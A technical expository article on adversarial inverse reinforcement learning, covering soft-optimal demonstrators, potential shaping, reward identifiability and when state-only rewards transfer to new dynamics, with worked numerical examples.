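# Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning and the recovery of state-only rewards

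## Inferring a reward from behaviour

Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) is a machine-learning method for inferring a reward function from demonstrations. A reward function assigns numbers to states of the world or to actions taken in them, and a demonstration is a record of a person or program doing a task well. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) introduced the method. AIRL trains two models against each other: a policy that imitates the demonstrator, and a classifier that is trained to distinguish the imitation from the original. The reward is then extracted from the classifier. Much of the interest in AIRL comes from a theorem that if the reward depends only on the state and the environment meets certain conditions, the learned reward equals the demonstrator's true reward up to an added constant. Such a reward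 remains valid when the workings of the environment change. Later papers have corrected the conditions, relaxed them and extended them to new settings.

### Decision processes and their inverse

The theory uses a Markov decision process, the standard model of sequential decisions. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward r, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, a distribution over starting states, and the dynamics T(s′|s,a), which give the probability of each next state s′ after action a in state s. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The dynamics are deterministic if each action in each state has only one possible next state. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. Running a policy produces a trajectory, a sequence of states and actions, and its return is the sum of the rewards along it, with the reward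 at step t multiplied by γ^t. In general, the reward can depend on the state, the action and the next state. A state-action reward r(s,a) ignores the next state, and a state-only reward r(s) ignores the action as well.

A robot stands at a fork between two doors, where the reward is 1. The left door leads to a room with a charger, where the reward is 1 at every step. The right door leads to an empty room, where the reward is always 0. Neither room has an exit. With γ = 0.5, the charging room has a value of 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2, and the empty room has a value of 0.

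Reinforcement learning starts from a reward and looks for a policy with a high expected return. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defined the inverse problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. This is useful because people often find it easier to do a task than to write down a reward function for it. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that even putting a peg in a hole using camera images requires a non-trivial reward function. The method also works at scale. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a model of route preferences with 360 million parameters, which Google Maps researchers fitted to 110 million trips. Its recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

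Behavioural cloning copies the demonstrator's actions directly, without inferring a reward. It uses supervised learning to train a policy to repeat what the demonstrator did in each recorded state. Small errors lead the policy into states that the records do not cover, where it makes more errors. Even a good copied policy contains no information about what the actions were for.

### Why a perfect demonstrator reveals little

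If the robot at the fork is strictly optimal, an observer who knows the dynamics and watches it go left a thousand times learns only that the charging room gives at least as much reward as the empty one. The observer can't tell how much more, because the robot would go left whether the difference were 0.01 or 1,000. The two rooms might even give the same reward, since every action would then be optimal. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that the standard example of the difficulty is a constant reward, which is consistent with any optimal behaviour. Ng and Russell had already identified this degeneracy as a key issue, and proposed choosing, among the rewards that fit, one under which the demonstrator beats every alternative policy by a wide margin.

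Real demonstrations add a further problem because they vary. A strictly optimal policy picks one action per state unless two actions tie exactly. If the robot goes right just once in the thousand trials, every reward that strictly prefers the left door gives the data probability zero. The only rewards still consistent with the data are those under which the rooms are equally good, even though the robot went left in the other 999 trials. Rawat and Rust describe the same problem in economics, where people in the same observed circumstances make different choices and a model of strict optimisation cannot explain it.

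### The soft-optimal demonstrator

The usual remedy is to assume a demonstrator who mostly chooses well and makes large mistakes less often than small ones. Formally, the demonstrator follows the soft-optimal policy, which maximises the expected discounted sum of reward plus entropy. The entropy of the policy in state s is H = −Σ_a π(a|s) log π(a|s), which measures how spread out the choice is. With two actions, it runs from 0 when one action is certain to log 2 ≈ 0.69 (natural log) when both are equally likely.

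The soft value Q(s,a) of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted soft value of the state it leads to. The soft value V(s) of a state is a smoothed maximum of Q(s,a) over the actions. The soft advantage A(s,a) is Q(s,a) − V(s).

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ T(s′|s,a) V(s′)

V(s) = log Σ_a exp Q(s,a)

A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

These are the soft Bellman equations. Ordinary dynamic programming uses the same first equation but sets V(s) to the largest Q(s,a) over actions. For γ below 1, the soft equations have a unique solution, and repeated substitution from any initial guess converges to it.

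The form of the policy follows from maximising in one state at a time. Given the values Q(s,a), the agent chooses probabilities π(a|s) that sum to 1 so as to maximise Σ_a π(a|s) [Q(s,a) − log π(a|s)]. Setting the derivative with respect to each probability equal to a common multiplier gives Q(s,a) − log π(a|s) − 1 = λ, so π(a|s) is proportional to exp Q(s,a). The probabilities must sum to 1, and the normalising factor is Σ_a exp Q(s,a), which is exp V(s) by definition. Hence

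π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s)) = exp A(s,a).

Substituting this back shows that the maximum attained is V(s) itself, which is why the logarithm of summed exponentials appears in the second equation.

At the fork, the left door has Q = 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 and the right door has Q = 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 1. The state's soft value is V = log(e² + e¹) = log 10.107 = 2.313.

| Door | Q | A = Q − V | π = exp A |
|---|---|---|---|
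| Left | 2 | −0.313 | 0.731 |
| Right | 1 | −1.313 | 0.269 |

The soft-optimal robot goes left about 73 times in 100. The frequencies of its two choices give far more information about the reward than the strictly optimal robot's behaviour does, because the logarithm of their ratio, log(0.731/0.269) = 1, is the difference between the two Q values. They also fix the scale of the reward. Multiplying every reward by ten leaves the strictly optimal robot's behaviour unchanged, but makes the soft-optimal robot take the right door only about once in 22,000 trials.

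Rawat and Rust doubt that people care about the entropy of their own choices, but they show that economists had already derived the same formula from different assumptions. In the economists' models, the agent is strictly optimal but responds to passing influences on each option that the observer cannot see. If those influences follow a Gumbel distribution, the choice probabilities are again exp A. The formula therefore does not depend on people preferring randomness. It does require mistakes to be of the right kind, because a demonstrator who makes the same serious error every time will look, under this model, like someone who wanted the result.

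### The likelihood that reward learning maximises

Once the model assigns a probability to every action, the observer can fit a reward by maximum likelihood. Let r_θ be a reward with adjustable parameters θ, for instance the weights of a neural network, and let π_θ and A_θ be its soft-optimal policy and soft advantage. Maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a framework due to Brian Ziebart, chooses θ to maximise

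L(θ) = E_D[Σ_t γ^t log π_θ(a_t|s_t)] = E_D[Σ_t γ^t A_θ(s_t,a_t)],

where E_D is the average over demonstrations. The probabilities of the environment's own moves do not depend on θ and drop out. Gleave and Toyer caution that for γ below 1 the weights γ^t stop this from being the logarithm of a true probability distribution, though the objective still works as intended. Writing A_θ out by the soft Bellman equations makes most of the terms cancel in pairs, and what remains is

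L(θ) = E_D[Σ_t γ^t r_θ(s_t,a_t)] − E[V_θ(s_0)].

The first term is the return that the demonstrator collects under the proposed reward. The second is the highest return, including entropy, that any policy could collect from the starting state. A reward that is high everywhere has no advantage, because it raises both terms. The gradient is also a difference, the discounted sum of ∇r_θ along the demonstrations minus the same sum along trajectories of π_θ. Learning therefore raises the reward where the demonstrator goes more often than π_θ and lowers it where the demonstrator goes less often.

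Suppose the observer first guesses that both rooms have reward 0. The model then gives each door at the fork a probability of 0.5, but 731 of the 1,000 demonstrated turns were to the left, towards the charging room. The gradient with respect to the charging room's reward is therefore 0.731 − 0.5 = 0.231, so fitting raises that reward. Fitting stops when the charging room's reward is 1 higher than the empty room's, which is the correct difference. The reward at the fork itself cancels out when the two doors are compared, so these data cannot determine it.

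An earlier, non-causal version of the framework gave each whole trajectory a probability proportional to the exponential of its return. The two versions agree when the dynamics are deterministic, but when they are random, the trajectory version treats chance outcomes as something the agent can choose. In an example that Gleave and Toyer adapt from Ziebart, an agent can walk safely to a goal with reward 1 or take a shortcut that ends half the time at the goal and half the time in a state with reward −100. The trajectory version treats the lucky outcome as available for a penalty of log 2, and with enough discounting it predicts that the agent will take the shortcut. Fu and colleagues name the causal framework as their basis, but the likelihood they write down has the trajectory form, with the dynamics multiplied in, and is exact only when transitions are deterministic.

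### Two adversarial predecessors

Maximising the likelihood directly means solving the soft Bellman equations again after every change to θ. This requires known dynamics and few enough states to enumerate, and neither condition holds for a walking robot. AIRL grew out of two methods that avoid this by using ideas from generative adversarial networks, in which a generator imitates some data and a classifier, called the discriminator, learns to distinguish the imitations from the data. If p is the density of the data and q that of the imitations, the best possible discriminator outputs p/(p + q), which is one half everywhere when the imitation is perfect.

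Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (GAIL), made the generator a policy. GAIL shows the discriminator single state-action pairs from the demonstrator and the learner, and trains the policy by reinforcement learning to make the two indistinguishable. It copies behaviour very well. On a simulated humanoid, it matched the expert at every quantity of demonstrations tested, whereas behavioural cloning never exceeded 60 per cent of the expert's performance. But GAIL does not produce a usable reward, so its users keep the policy and discard the discriminator. As the copy approaches perfection, the discriminator's output approaches one half for every state and action, which makes the reward constant.

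Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, found a way to recover the reward from the discriminator. The learner's policy is known, so the probability π(τ) that it assigns to the actions in a trajectory τ need not be learned. They wrote this probability into the discriminator, D(τ) = exp f(τ) / (exp f(τ) + π(τ)), so that only f had to be fitted. At the optimum D is one half everywhere, but for deterministic dynamics f equals the trajectory's total reward minus a constant. They proved that training this discriminator follows the gradient of the maximum entropy likelihood. Fu and colleagues were the first to test the method, which they call GAN-GCL after guided cost learning, an earlier sampling-based algorithm. On a simulated four-legged "ant" it scored 461, against 1,359 for GAIL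 and 1,538 for the expert. Fu and colleagues attribute the low score to the use of whole trajectories, on which a discriminator easily overfits and gives the policy a poor signal. AIRL keeps the policy's probability in the discriminator but classifies single steps instead of whole trajectories.

### A reward that fits and fails

A reward that fits the demonstrations can still fail when the environment changes. Suppose the robot instead receives −0.313 for choosing the left door, −1.313 for choosing the right, and nothing in either room. These values are the soft advantages from the table. They produce the same policy as the true reward, 73 per cent left and 27 per cent right, so no number of demonstrations at this fork can distinguish the two rewards. The rewards differ by potential shaping, a change to the reward that leaves optimal policies unchanged. If the rooms are swapped so that the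 charger is behind the right door, an agent trained on the true reward goes right 73 per cent of the time. An agent trained on the substitute still usually goes left, to the empty room, because its reward encodes the old layout. This raises the question of when a learned reward can be used in an environment that works differently from the one in which it was learned.

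## Potential shaping and what demonstrations leave open

The two rewards at the fork belong to a large family. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number, called a potential, to each state. Potential shaping turns a reward r into

r′(s,a,s′) = r(s,a,s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

On each step the agent gains the discounted potential of the state it enters and loses the potential of the state it leaves. The substitute reward at the fork comes from setting the potential Φ equal to the soft value, which is 2.313 at the fork, 2 in the charging room and 0 in the empty room. Going left then gives 1 + 0.5 × 2 − 2.313 = −0.313, and each step inside the charging room gives 1 + 0.5 × 2 − 2 = 0.

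### Why shaping leaves behaviour unchanged

To speed up learning, programmers often add rewards to a task, such as a bonus for getting closer to a goal. But a careless bonus changes the task. If an agent gains a point for every step towards the goal and loses nothing for stepping away, it may do best by walking back and forth. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known failures of reward shaping to bonuses that do not come from a potential. They proved that bonuses that come from a potential Φ, in the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), never alter the optimal policy. The course notes *Reward Shaping* credit Porteus with a similar result in 1975.

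The proof is a telescoping sum. Along a trajectory s_0, s_1, s_2, …, the shaping terms add the following to the return:

[γΦ(s_1) − Φ(s_0)] + γ[γΦ(s_2) − Φ(s_1)] + γ²[γΦ(s_3) − Φ(s_2)] + …

The term γΦ(s_1) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels, as does every later potential except the last. After T steps, only γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0) remains. If γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded, the first term shrinks to zero as T grows, so the return changes by −Φ(s_0). The agent does not choose its starting state, so the return changes by the same amount for every policy and their ranking stays the same. The argument does not use T(s′|s,a), so it holds under any dynamics. It also holds for soft-optimal policies, because shaping does not change the entropy term.

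Walking back and forth no longer helps, because a round trip from s to any state x adds γΦ(x) − Φ(s) + γ[γΦ(s) − Φ(x)] = −(1 − γ²)Φ(s), which does not depend on x. In tasks that end, however, the term γ^T Φ(s_T) does not vanish, and the agent may be able to choose where it finishes. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) therefore require the potential to be zero in terminal states in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*.

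Shaping lowers both Q(s,a) and V(s) by Φ(s), so their difference, the advantage A(s,a), stays the same. *Reward Shaping* points out that each policy also falls short of the optimum by the same amount under both rewards, so near-optimal policies remain near-optimal. A soft-optimal demonstrator chooses actions with probability exp A(s,a), so its behaviour does not depend on Φ.

### The converse, when the dynamics are unknown

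Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that if nothing is known about the dynamics, potential shaping is the only addition to a reward that is certain to preserve the optimal policies. To see why, suppose an added term F(s,a,s′) has different discounted sums along two infinite trajectories from the same state. If the agent can choose between these trajectories and the true reward is zero everywhere, every policy is optimal, but adding F makes the trajectory with the smaller sum suboptimal. An F that always preserves the optimal policies must therefore have the same sum, G(s), along every trajectory from s. Splitting off the first step gives G(s) = F(s,a,s′) + γG(s′), and with Φ = −G this rearranges to F(s,a,s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

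The original converse assumes that any action might lead from any state to any other. Reward designers often know more than this. Someone designing a reward for a robot on a grid may not know where the walls are, but does know that the robot cannot jump across the room. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) proves the converse under a weaker assumption, starting from a list of transitions that might be possible. Whenever the list allows moves from s to two different states, it must also allow one action to lead to the first state and a different action to lead to the second, so that the agent might be able to control which of the two it reaches. Under this condition, bounded potential shaping is still the only safe addition to the reward. Some condition of this kind is necessary, because an agent with a single action in every state behaves the same way whatever we add to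 its reward.

### Every reward that fits one policy

Unlike a designer who must allow for every possible environment, someone learning from demonstrations sees only one environment, with fixed dynamics. If the demonstrator is soft-optimal and can get from any state to any other, the learner can recover both the policy and the dynamics from a long enough record by counting frequencies. The remaining problem is to find all the rewards that could have produced that policy in that environment.

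Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, gave the complete answer for state-action rewards. Fix a policy π that gives every action a positive probability, and choose any function v of the state. Exactly one reward then has v as its soft value function and π as its soft-optimal policy:

r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ_s′ T(s′|s,a) v(s′).

Substituting this reward into the soft Bellman equations confirms it. If v is the value of the next state, then Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ T(s′|s,a) v(s′) = log π(a|s) + v(s). Summing exp(Q(s,a)) over actions and taking the logarithm gives v(s) + log Σ_a π(a|s), which is v(s) because the probabilities sum to 1. So v solves the equations, and the resulting policy is exp(Q(s,a) − v(s)) = π(a|s).

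Cao and colleagues then rule out a second solution. They let g(s) be the soft value of this reward minus v(s), and show that the smallest value of g is at least γ times itself and the largest is at most γ times itself. Because γ is below 1, the smallest value cannot be negative and the largest cannot be positive, so g is zero everywhere. Each v has only one corresponding reward because, once π and v are fixed, the soft Bellman equations can be solved directly for r(s,a).

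The theorem means that a policy carries no information about the demonstrator's value function. An observer could pick v = 0, which gives the reward log π(a|s), the soft advantage. Under this reward, the demonstrator cares only about its immediate choice and expects no future value. Any other v divides the same preferences differently between immediate reward and future value.

With n states and k actions, a state-action reward consists of nk numbers. The policy determines only k − 1 independent numbers in each state, since the last probability follows from the others, or n(k − 1) in all. The reward is therefore ambiguous by nk − n(k − 1) = n free numbers, one value of v for each state. One of these degrees of freedom is harmless, because raising v by c everywhere adds (1 − γ)c to every reward and changes no policy in any environment. The other n − 1 can affect the policy once the dynamics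 change.

### How the two results differ

Ng and colleagues describe additions that preserve optimal policies under all dynamics. Cao and colleagues describe all the rewards that fit one policy under one set of dynamics. The formulas are close relatives, which makes the two results easy to confuse. Take the rewards that go with two value functions v_1 and v_2, subtract the first from the second, and write Φ for v_1 − v_2. The difference is

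γ Σ_s′ T(s′|s,a) Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

This is potential shaping with the potential of the next state replaced by its average under T. The replacement doesn't change behaviour in the environment of the demonstrations. But the averaged term is a fixed number for each state and action, computed from the original dynamics. Ng and colleagues' guarantee covers a shaping term that depends on the state the agent actually reaches, so it doesn't carry over to the averaged term when the dynamics change.

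Skalse and colleagues connect the two results by letting the reward also depend on the next state. They show that a soft-optimal policy determines such a reward up to potential shaping and S′-redistribution, which moves reward among the possible next states of an action while keeping the average the same. S′-redistribution also allows any change to the reward for impossible transitions, since these don't affect the average. For state-action rewards there is nothing to redistribute, so only the averaged shaping term remains.

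A strictly optimal demonstrator leaves far more rewards possible. By another of their theorems, a second reward fits the demonstrations as well as the first if some function Ψ of the state can serve as its value function. That is, the second reward plus γΨ(s′) must average exactly Ψ(s) for the optimal actions and fall below Ψ(s), by any amount, for all the others.

### Three states and a swap

Fu and colleagues give a three-state example of the failure seen when the rooms at the fork were swapped. An agent starts in state S, where action a leads to state A and action b leads to state B. The only action in A or B leads back to S. The true reward is +1 in A, −1 in B and 0 in S. The original example has no discounting, which makes the returns infinite, but setting γ = 0.9 makes them finite.

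The best policy always chooses a. Starting from S, its rewards alternate between 0 in S and 1 in A, so its return is 0.9 + 0.9³ + 0.9⁵ + … = 0.9/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 4.74.

We now shape the reward with Φ(S) = 0, Φ(A) = 1 and Φ(B) = −1. Choosing a in S gives 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9, and choosing b gives −0.9. Leaving A gives 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 1 = 0, and leaving B gives −1 + 0 + 1 = 0. All the reward has moved from states A and B to the choice made in S. Always choosing a now yields 0.9 + 0 + 0.9³ + 0 + …, which is again about 4.74. The shaped and original returns are equal because Φ(S) = 0.

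A soft-optimal demonstrator behaves identically under both rewards as well. The value of being back in S cancels when it compares the two actions, so Q(S,a) − Q(S,b) = 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 × (−1) = 1.8 under the true reward, and 0.9 − (−0.9) = 1.8 under the shaped one. Either way it chooses a with probability 0.86. That probability is the only information in the demonstrations, and it imposes one equation on the four rewards to be learned:

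[r(S,a) + 0.9 r(A)] − [r(S,b) + 0.9 r(B)] = 1.8.

One equation in four unknowns leaves three free numbers, the same as the number of states. The table lists four choices of v and the reward that Cao and colleagues' formula assigns to each. All four rewards produce the 0.86 policy in the original environment. The last column gives the probability that a soft-optimal agent chooses a if it trains on the same reward after the actions' destinations are swapped, so that a leads to B and b leads to A.

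| v(S), v(A), v(B) | r(S,a) | r(S,b) | r(A) | r(B) | Probability of a after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.54, 5.99, 3.99 (true reward) | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.14 |
| 5.54, 4.99, 4.99 (shaped reward) | 0.9 | −0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.86 |
| 0, 0, 0 (soft advantage) | −0.15 | −1.95 | 0 | 0 | 0.86 |
| 0, 10, −10 | −9.15 | 7.05 | 10 | −10 | below 0.01 |

The last row shows how arbitrary v can be. In that row, the immediate reward for b exceeds the one for a by more than 16, but the agent still prefers a in the original environment because of the later rewards.

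After the swap, an agent that maximises the true reward switches to b, reaches A every time and again earns 4.74. An agent that maximises the shaped reward keeps choosing a, since the table of rewards still lists 0.9 for that action in S. Its computed return from S is still 4.74, but it now visits B on every round and its true return is −4.74. The soft-optimal version does somewhat better after the swap only because it sometimes fails to choose a. Its average true return, excluding entropy, goes from about +3.39 before the swap to −3.39 after it.

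This is consistent with the invariance theorem. If the programmer stored the shaping term as a function of the next state, a would give 0.9 × Φ(B) = −0.9 after the swap and b would give +0.9, and the agent would correctly change to b. The failure comes from recording the reward by state and action, which fixes the term at its old value. Letting the learned reward depend on the next state is not enough to solve the problem. The demonstrations never include a move from S to B by action a, so they don't constrain the reward for that move, and a model that assigns it 0.9 fits them as well as one that assigns −0.9.

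Whether this ambiguity matters depends on what the reward is for. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) observe that recovering a demonstrator's true intentions is necessary for understanding its motives but not for imitating it. Reusing a reward under new dynamics also requires more than imitation does, because all four rewards in the table are equally good for imitation but only some still work when the dynamics change. Fu and colleagues rule out the others by restricting the form of the learned reward. Of the four rewards, only the true one gives the same number for both actions in S.

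## Disentangled rewards and why they must depend on the state alone

Fu and colleagues call a reward disentangled if it stays correct when the dynamics change. By their Definition 5.1, a reward r′(s,a,s′) is disentangled with respect to a true reward r(s,a,s′) and a set of dynamics 𝒯 if both rewards have the same optimal policy under every T in 𝒯:

π*(a|s) under r′ and T = π*(a|s) under r and T, for all s, a and all T in 𝒯.

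"Optimal" here means soft-optimal, so the two policies must assign the same probability to every action in each state. Because the soft-optimal policy is exp(Q(s,a) − V(s)), this happens exactly when the Q values differ by a function of the state, Q′(s,a) = Q(s,a) − f(s), where f may be different for each T. A reward is disentangled only with respect to a particular true reward and a particular set of dynamics.

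### Three things it is easily confused with

Explaining the demonstrator's behaviour in the source environment is enough for a reward to meet the definition only when 𝒯 contains no other environment. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives an extreme case. There are two states, the true reward is 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0, and the next state is state 0 with probability 0.75 whatever the agent does. Since its actions have no effect, the demonstrator chooses at random, and the true reward with its sign reversed explains this behaviour perfectly. If each action instead leads to a different state, with γ = 0.9, an agent trained on the true reward heads for state 1 in 71 per cent of its choices, and an agent trained on the reversed reward does so in 29 per cent. Both rewards are state-only,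 so restricting rewards to that form does not ensure that they transfer if the source environment is uninformative.

A reward that equals the true one plus a constant c is disentangled under all dynamics, at least in tasks that never end, because it raises every policy's return by the same c/(1 − γ). The converse is false because potential shaping evaluated at the state the agent actually reaches also gives a disentangled reward, by the theorem of Ng and colleagues, and that reward can be very far from the true one plus a constant.

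A disentangled reward also differs from a policy that transfers. A policy is a single table of action probabilities, and in the three-state example no single table is right both before and after the swap. A disentangled reward produces the right table for each environment, but only by training a new policy there. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give this as the reason for inferring a reward, since a cloned policy remains tied to the dynamics it was trained on. The cloned policy may still do well if the change leaves the best actions the same.

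### The necessity theorem and its missing premise

Fu and colleagues state in Theorem 5.2 that a reward r′(s,a,s′) that is disentangled for all dynamics must be state-only. Taken literally, this is false, because the theorem needs a premise about the true reward and another about the form of r′.

The theorem requires the true reward to be state-only too, but Fu and colleagues state this assumption only in the appendix that contains the proof. Suppose instead that the true reward r subtracts one point whenever the agent takes action a, and let r′ be the same function. Identical rewards have the same optimal policy under any dynamics, so r′ is disentangled with respect to r even though it depends on the action.

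The learned reward must also not depend on the next state. If the true reward is r(s), then r(s) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) is disentangled for all dynamics but still depends on s′. The published proof does not account for this because it considers only the three-state swap, where the shaped reward is indexed by state and action. That case shows that one action-dependent reward fails, but the theorem requires all of them to fail.

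The theorem is correct for rewards of the form r′(s,a), and the proof is short. Under dynamics where the action does not affect the next state, a state-only true reward gives all actions in a state the same Q value, so the optimal policy picks among them uniformly. Under r′, the Q values of two actions a and b differ by r′(s,a) − r′(s,b). This difference must be zero for r′ to give the same uniform policy, so r′ cannot depend on the action.

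A similar argument proves the general case, with any true reward and at least two actions. Let F(s,a,s′) be r′ minus r. The two rewards share a soft-optimal policy under T exactly when the average of F over next states equals γ Σ_s′ T(s′|s,a) Φ_T(s′) − Φ_T(s) for some potential Φ_T, which may depend on T.

1. Choose dynamics under which every action in state x leaves the agent in x. Then F(x,a,x) = −(1 − γ)Φ_T(x), so the potential of x is −F(x,a,x)/(1 − γ), whatever happens in the other states. Call this number Φ(x).
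2. Now let action a lead from another state s to x, while action b keeps the agent in s. The equation for b gives s the potential Φ(s), just as in step 1.
3. The equation for a becomes F(s,a,x) = γΦ(x) − Φ(s), which is ordinary potential shaping.

A reward is disentangled under all dynamics if and only if it differs from the true reward by potential shaping evaluated at the state actually reached. If neither reward depends on the next state x, F cannot depend on x either, so Φ must be constant and r′ equals r plus a constant. Theorem 5.2 follows as a special case, because a state-only reward plus a constant is still state-only.

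### How much "all dynamics" asks for

"All dynamics" means every possible transition table T(s′|s,a), with the states, actions, reward and discount factor held fixed. This includes tables in which a robot crosses the building in one step or its motors do nothing. Someone who wants to reuse a reward usually needs it to work in a much smaller set of environments, so more rewards qualify as disentangled. For example, a state-action reward containing an averaged shaping term remains correct after any change that preserves the average potential of the next state for each state and action, such as redirecting an action from one state to another with the same potential.

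Exact equality of policies is still a demanding standard. In the three-state example, suppose a still leads to A and b to B, but the agent now stays in A or B with probability 0.5 at each step instead of always returning to S. Reaching A is now more valuable, so the policy under the true reward chooses a with probability 0.96. Under the shaped reward, with 0.9 for a and −0.9 for b, that probability is still 0.86. The shaped reward is therefore not disentangled for this pair of environments by Definition 5.1, although a strictly optimal agent would choose a every time under either reward.

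Fu and colleagues noted that the definition could allow some suboptimality but left this to others. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) call a learned reward ε-transferable to a set of dynamics if, under each of those dynamics, the policy trained on that reward has a shortfall of at most ε from the best achievable true return, including entropy. Villin and colleagues measure the worst such shortfall over a finite list of environments. A robotics laboratory might make such a list by varying the mass or friction of the objects its robot handles.

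Shrinking the set of environments helps little if we insist on exact equality. In *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023) study state-action rewards in environments that may also have safety constraints, which are upper limits on the expected total of certain costs. They find that all the rewards that fit the demonstrations agree on the optimal policy in every environment close to the source, for every setting of the limits, if and only if every fitting reward equals the true one plus a constant. This holds however narrowly "close" is defined. Identification up to shaping is therefore insufficient whenever there is more than one state and the learner considers all state-action rewards.

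Their proof looks for two environments that no non-constant shaping term can satisfy together. Arrange the states in a row. In one environment, action a stays put and action b moves one state to the right, except in the last state, where it also stays. In the other environment, the two actions exchange roles. Suppose the same change to the reward is a shaping term in both, with potential Φ in one and Ψ in the other. Then, for each state s before the last,

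−(1 − γ)Φ(s) = γΨ(s+1) − Ψ(s) and γΦ(s+1) − Φ(s) = −(1 − γ)Ψ(s).

Subtracting one equation from the other shows that Φ + Ψ is the same in every state. In the last state, both actions leave the agent in place, which forces Φ = Ψ there, and working back along the row gives the same value everywhere. The change to the reward is therefore a constant. This pair may differ greatly from the source environment, but Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour mix a little of each into dynamics near the source. The conclusion still holds for all but finitely many mixing weights, so the weights can be as small as they like.

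A slight change in friction need not ruin a learned reward. The theorem concerns exact agreement, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) also prove an approximate guarantee for small changes in the dynamics when the learner has a single demonstrator. For larger changes, Villin and colleagues describe transfer in terms of overlap. The source demonstrations reveal only some components of the reward, and the reward transfers to a target environment only if the optimal policy there depends mostly on those components.

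### Why most demonstrator models cannot guarantee transfer

Skalse and Abate show that assuming one of the usual alternative kinds of demonstrator does not remove these limits if the reward may depend on the state, the action and the next state. Their theorem covers every model in which the demonstrator's behaviour is unaffected by S′-redistribution, a change to the reward that leaves each action's average reward unchanged. This includes demonstrators that are strictly optimal, soft-optimal or Boltzmann-rational, meaning that they choose each action with a probability that increases with its ordinary Q value. If the target dynamics differ from the source dynamics in even one state, some rewards that fit the same demonstrations have different optimal policies in the target.

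The disagreement also does not shrink as the two environments become more alike. Skalse and Abate measure it with a distance that compares how two rewards rank policies, and the rewards that fit the demonstrations always reach the maximum distance of 1. In their example, a robot moves on a slippery grid whose edges wrap around. When it tries to go right, it moves right, up-right or down-right with equal probability, and the other directions work the same way. The first reward gives +1 for any move that ends a column to the right and −1 for any that ends a column to the left. The second gives −1 for a move straight right, +1 for a move straight left, +2 for either diagonal to the right and −2 for either diagonal to the left. On the slippery floor, trying to go right averages 1 under both rewards, since (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1. Trying to go left averages −1, and trying to go up or down averages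 0, so no demonstration on this floor can distinguish the two rewards. On a dry floor, where every move goes straight, the robot should go right under the first reward and left under the second.

Potential shaping causes the same trouble when the discount factor changes, provided there is at least one state where the action affects the next state. Suppose an agent can reach a goal either directly or through a stop on the way, and shaping adds 90 to the reward for reaching the stop and subtracts 100 from the reward for the step after it. With γ = 0.9 the two changes cancel, because 90 − 0.9 × 100 = 0, and behaviour stays the same. With γ = 0.8 the detour gains 90 − 80 = 10 points, which may be enough to make it the better route. If the shaping terms are large enough, even a tiny difference between the discount factors can reverse the choice.

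These worst-case results show that some fitting reward fails badly, but not how often a learning algorithm would pick it.

### What the restriction buys and what it costs

These negative results all let the learner consider a wide class of rewards, which the state-only restriction narrows. Skalse and Abate point out that forbidding dependence on the next state already removes S′-redistribution, so their theorem about new dynamics no longer applies. State-action rewards can still differ by shaping, and the theorem of Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023) shows that this alone prevents exact transfer. Forbidding dependence on the action as well removes every averaged shaping term that differs between two actions in the same state. In suitable environments, only constants remain, and Fu and colleagues try to identify those environments in their Theorem 5.1. A reward known up to a constant is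 also safe to use with a new discount factor, provided the learner fitted it using the demonstrator's discount factor.

All this requires the true reward to depend only on the state, as Skalse and Abate stress. Such a reward cannot express effort, energy use or how an agent does something, except where the state records them. It also implies that a soft-optimal demonstrator chooses equally often between two actions with the same consequences, which we can check. Suppose a robot can close a door gently or slam it, and the state records only that the door is closed. If a demonstrator nearly always closes it gently, no state-only reward can represent its preferences.

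When an action that carries a penalty also leads to a different state from the alternative, a state-only learner attributes the penalty to the state. Suppose that in the three-state example action a also carries an effort penalty of 1. Its advantage over b falls from 1.8 to 0.8, and the demonstrator chooses it 69 per cent of the time. A state-only reward can fit this behaviour only by making state A less attractive, so the learned difference between A and B is 0.8/0.9 = 0.89 instead of 2. After the swap, action a still carries the penalty and now leads to the bad state, so the demonstrator would choose it 6 per cent of the time, but the agent trained on the learned reward chooses it 31 per cent of the time.

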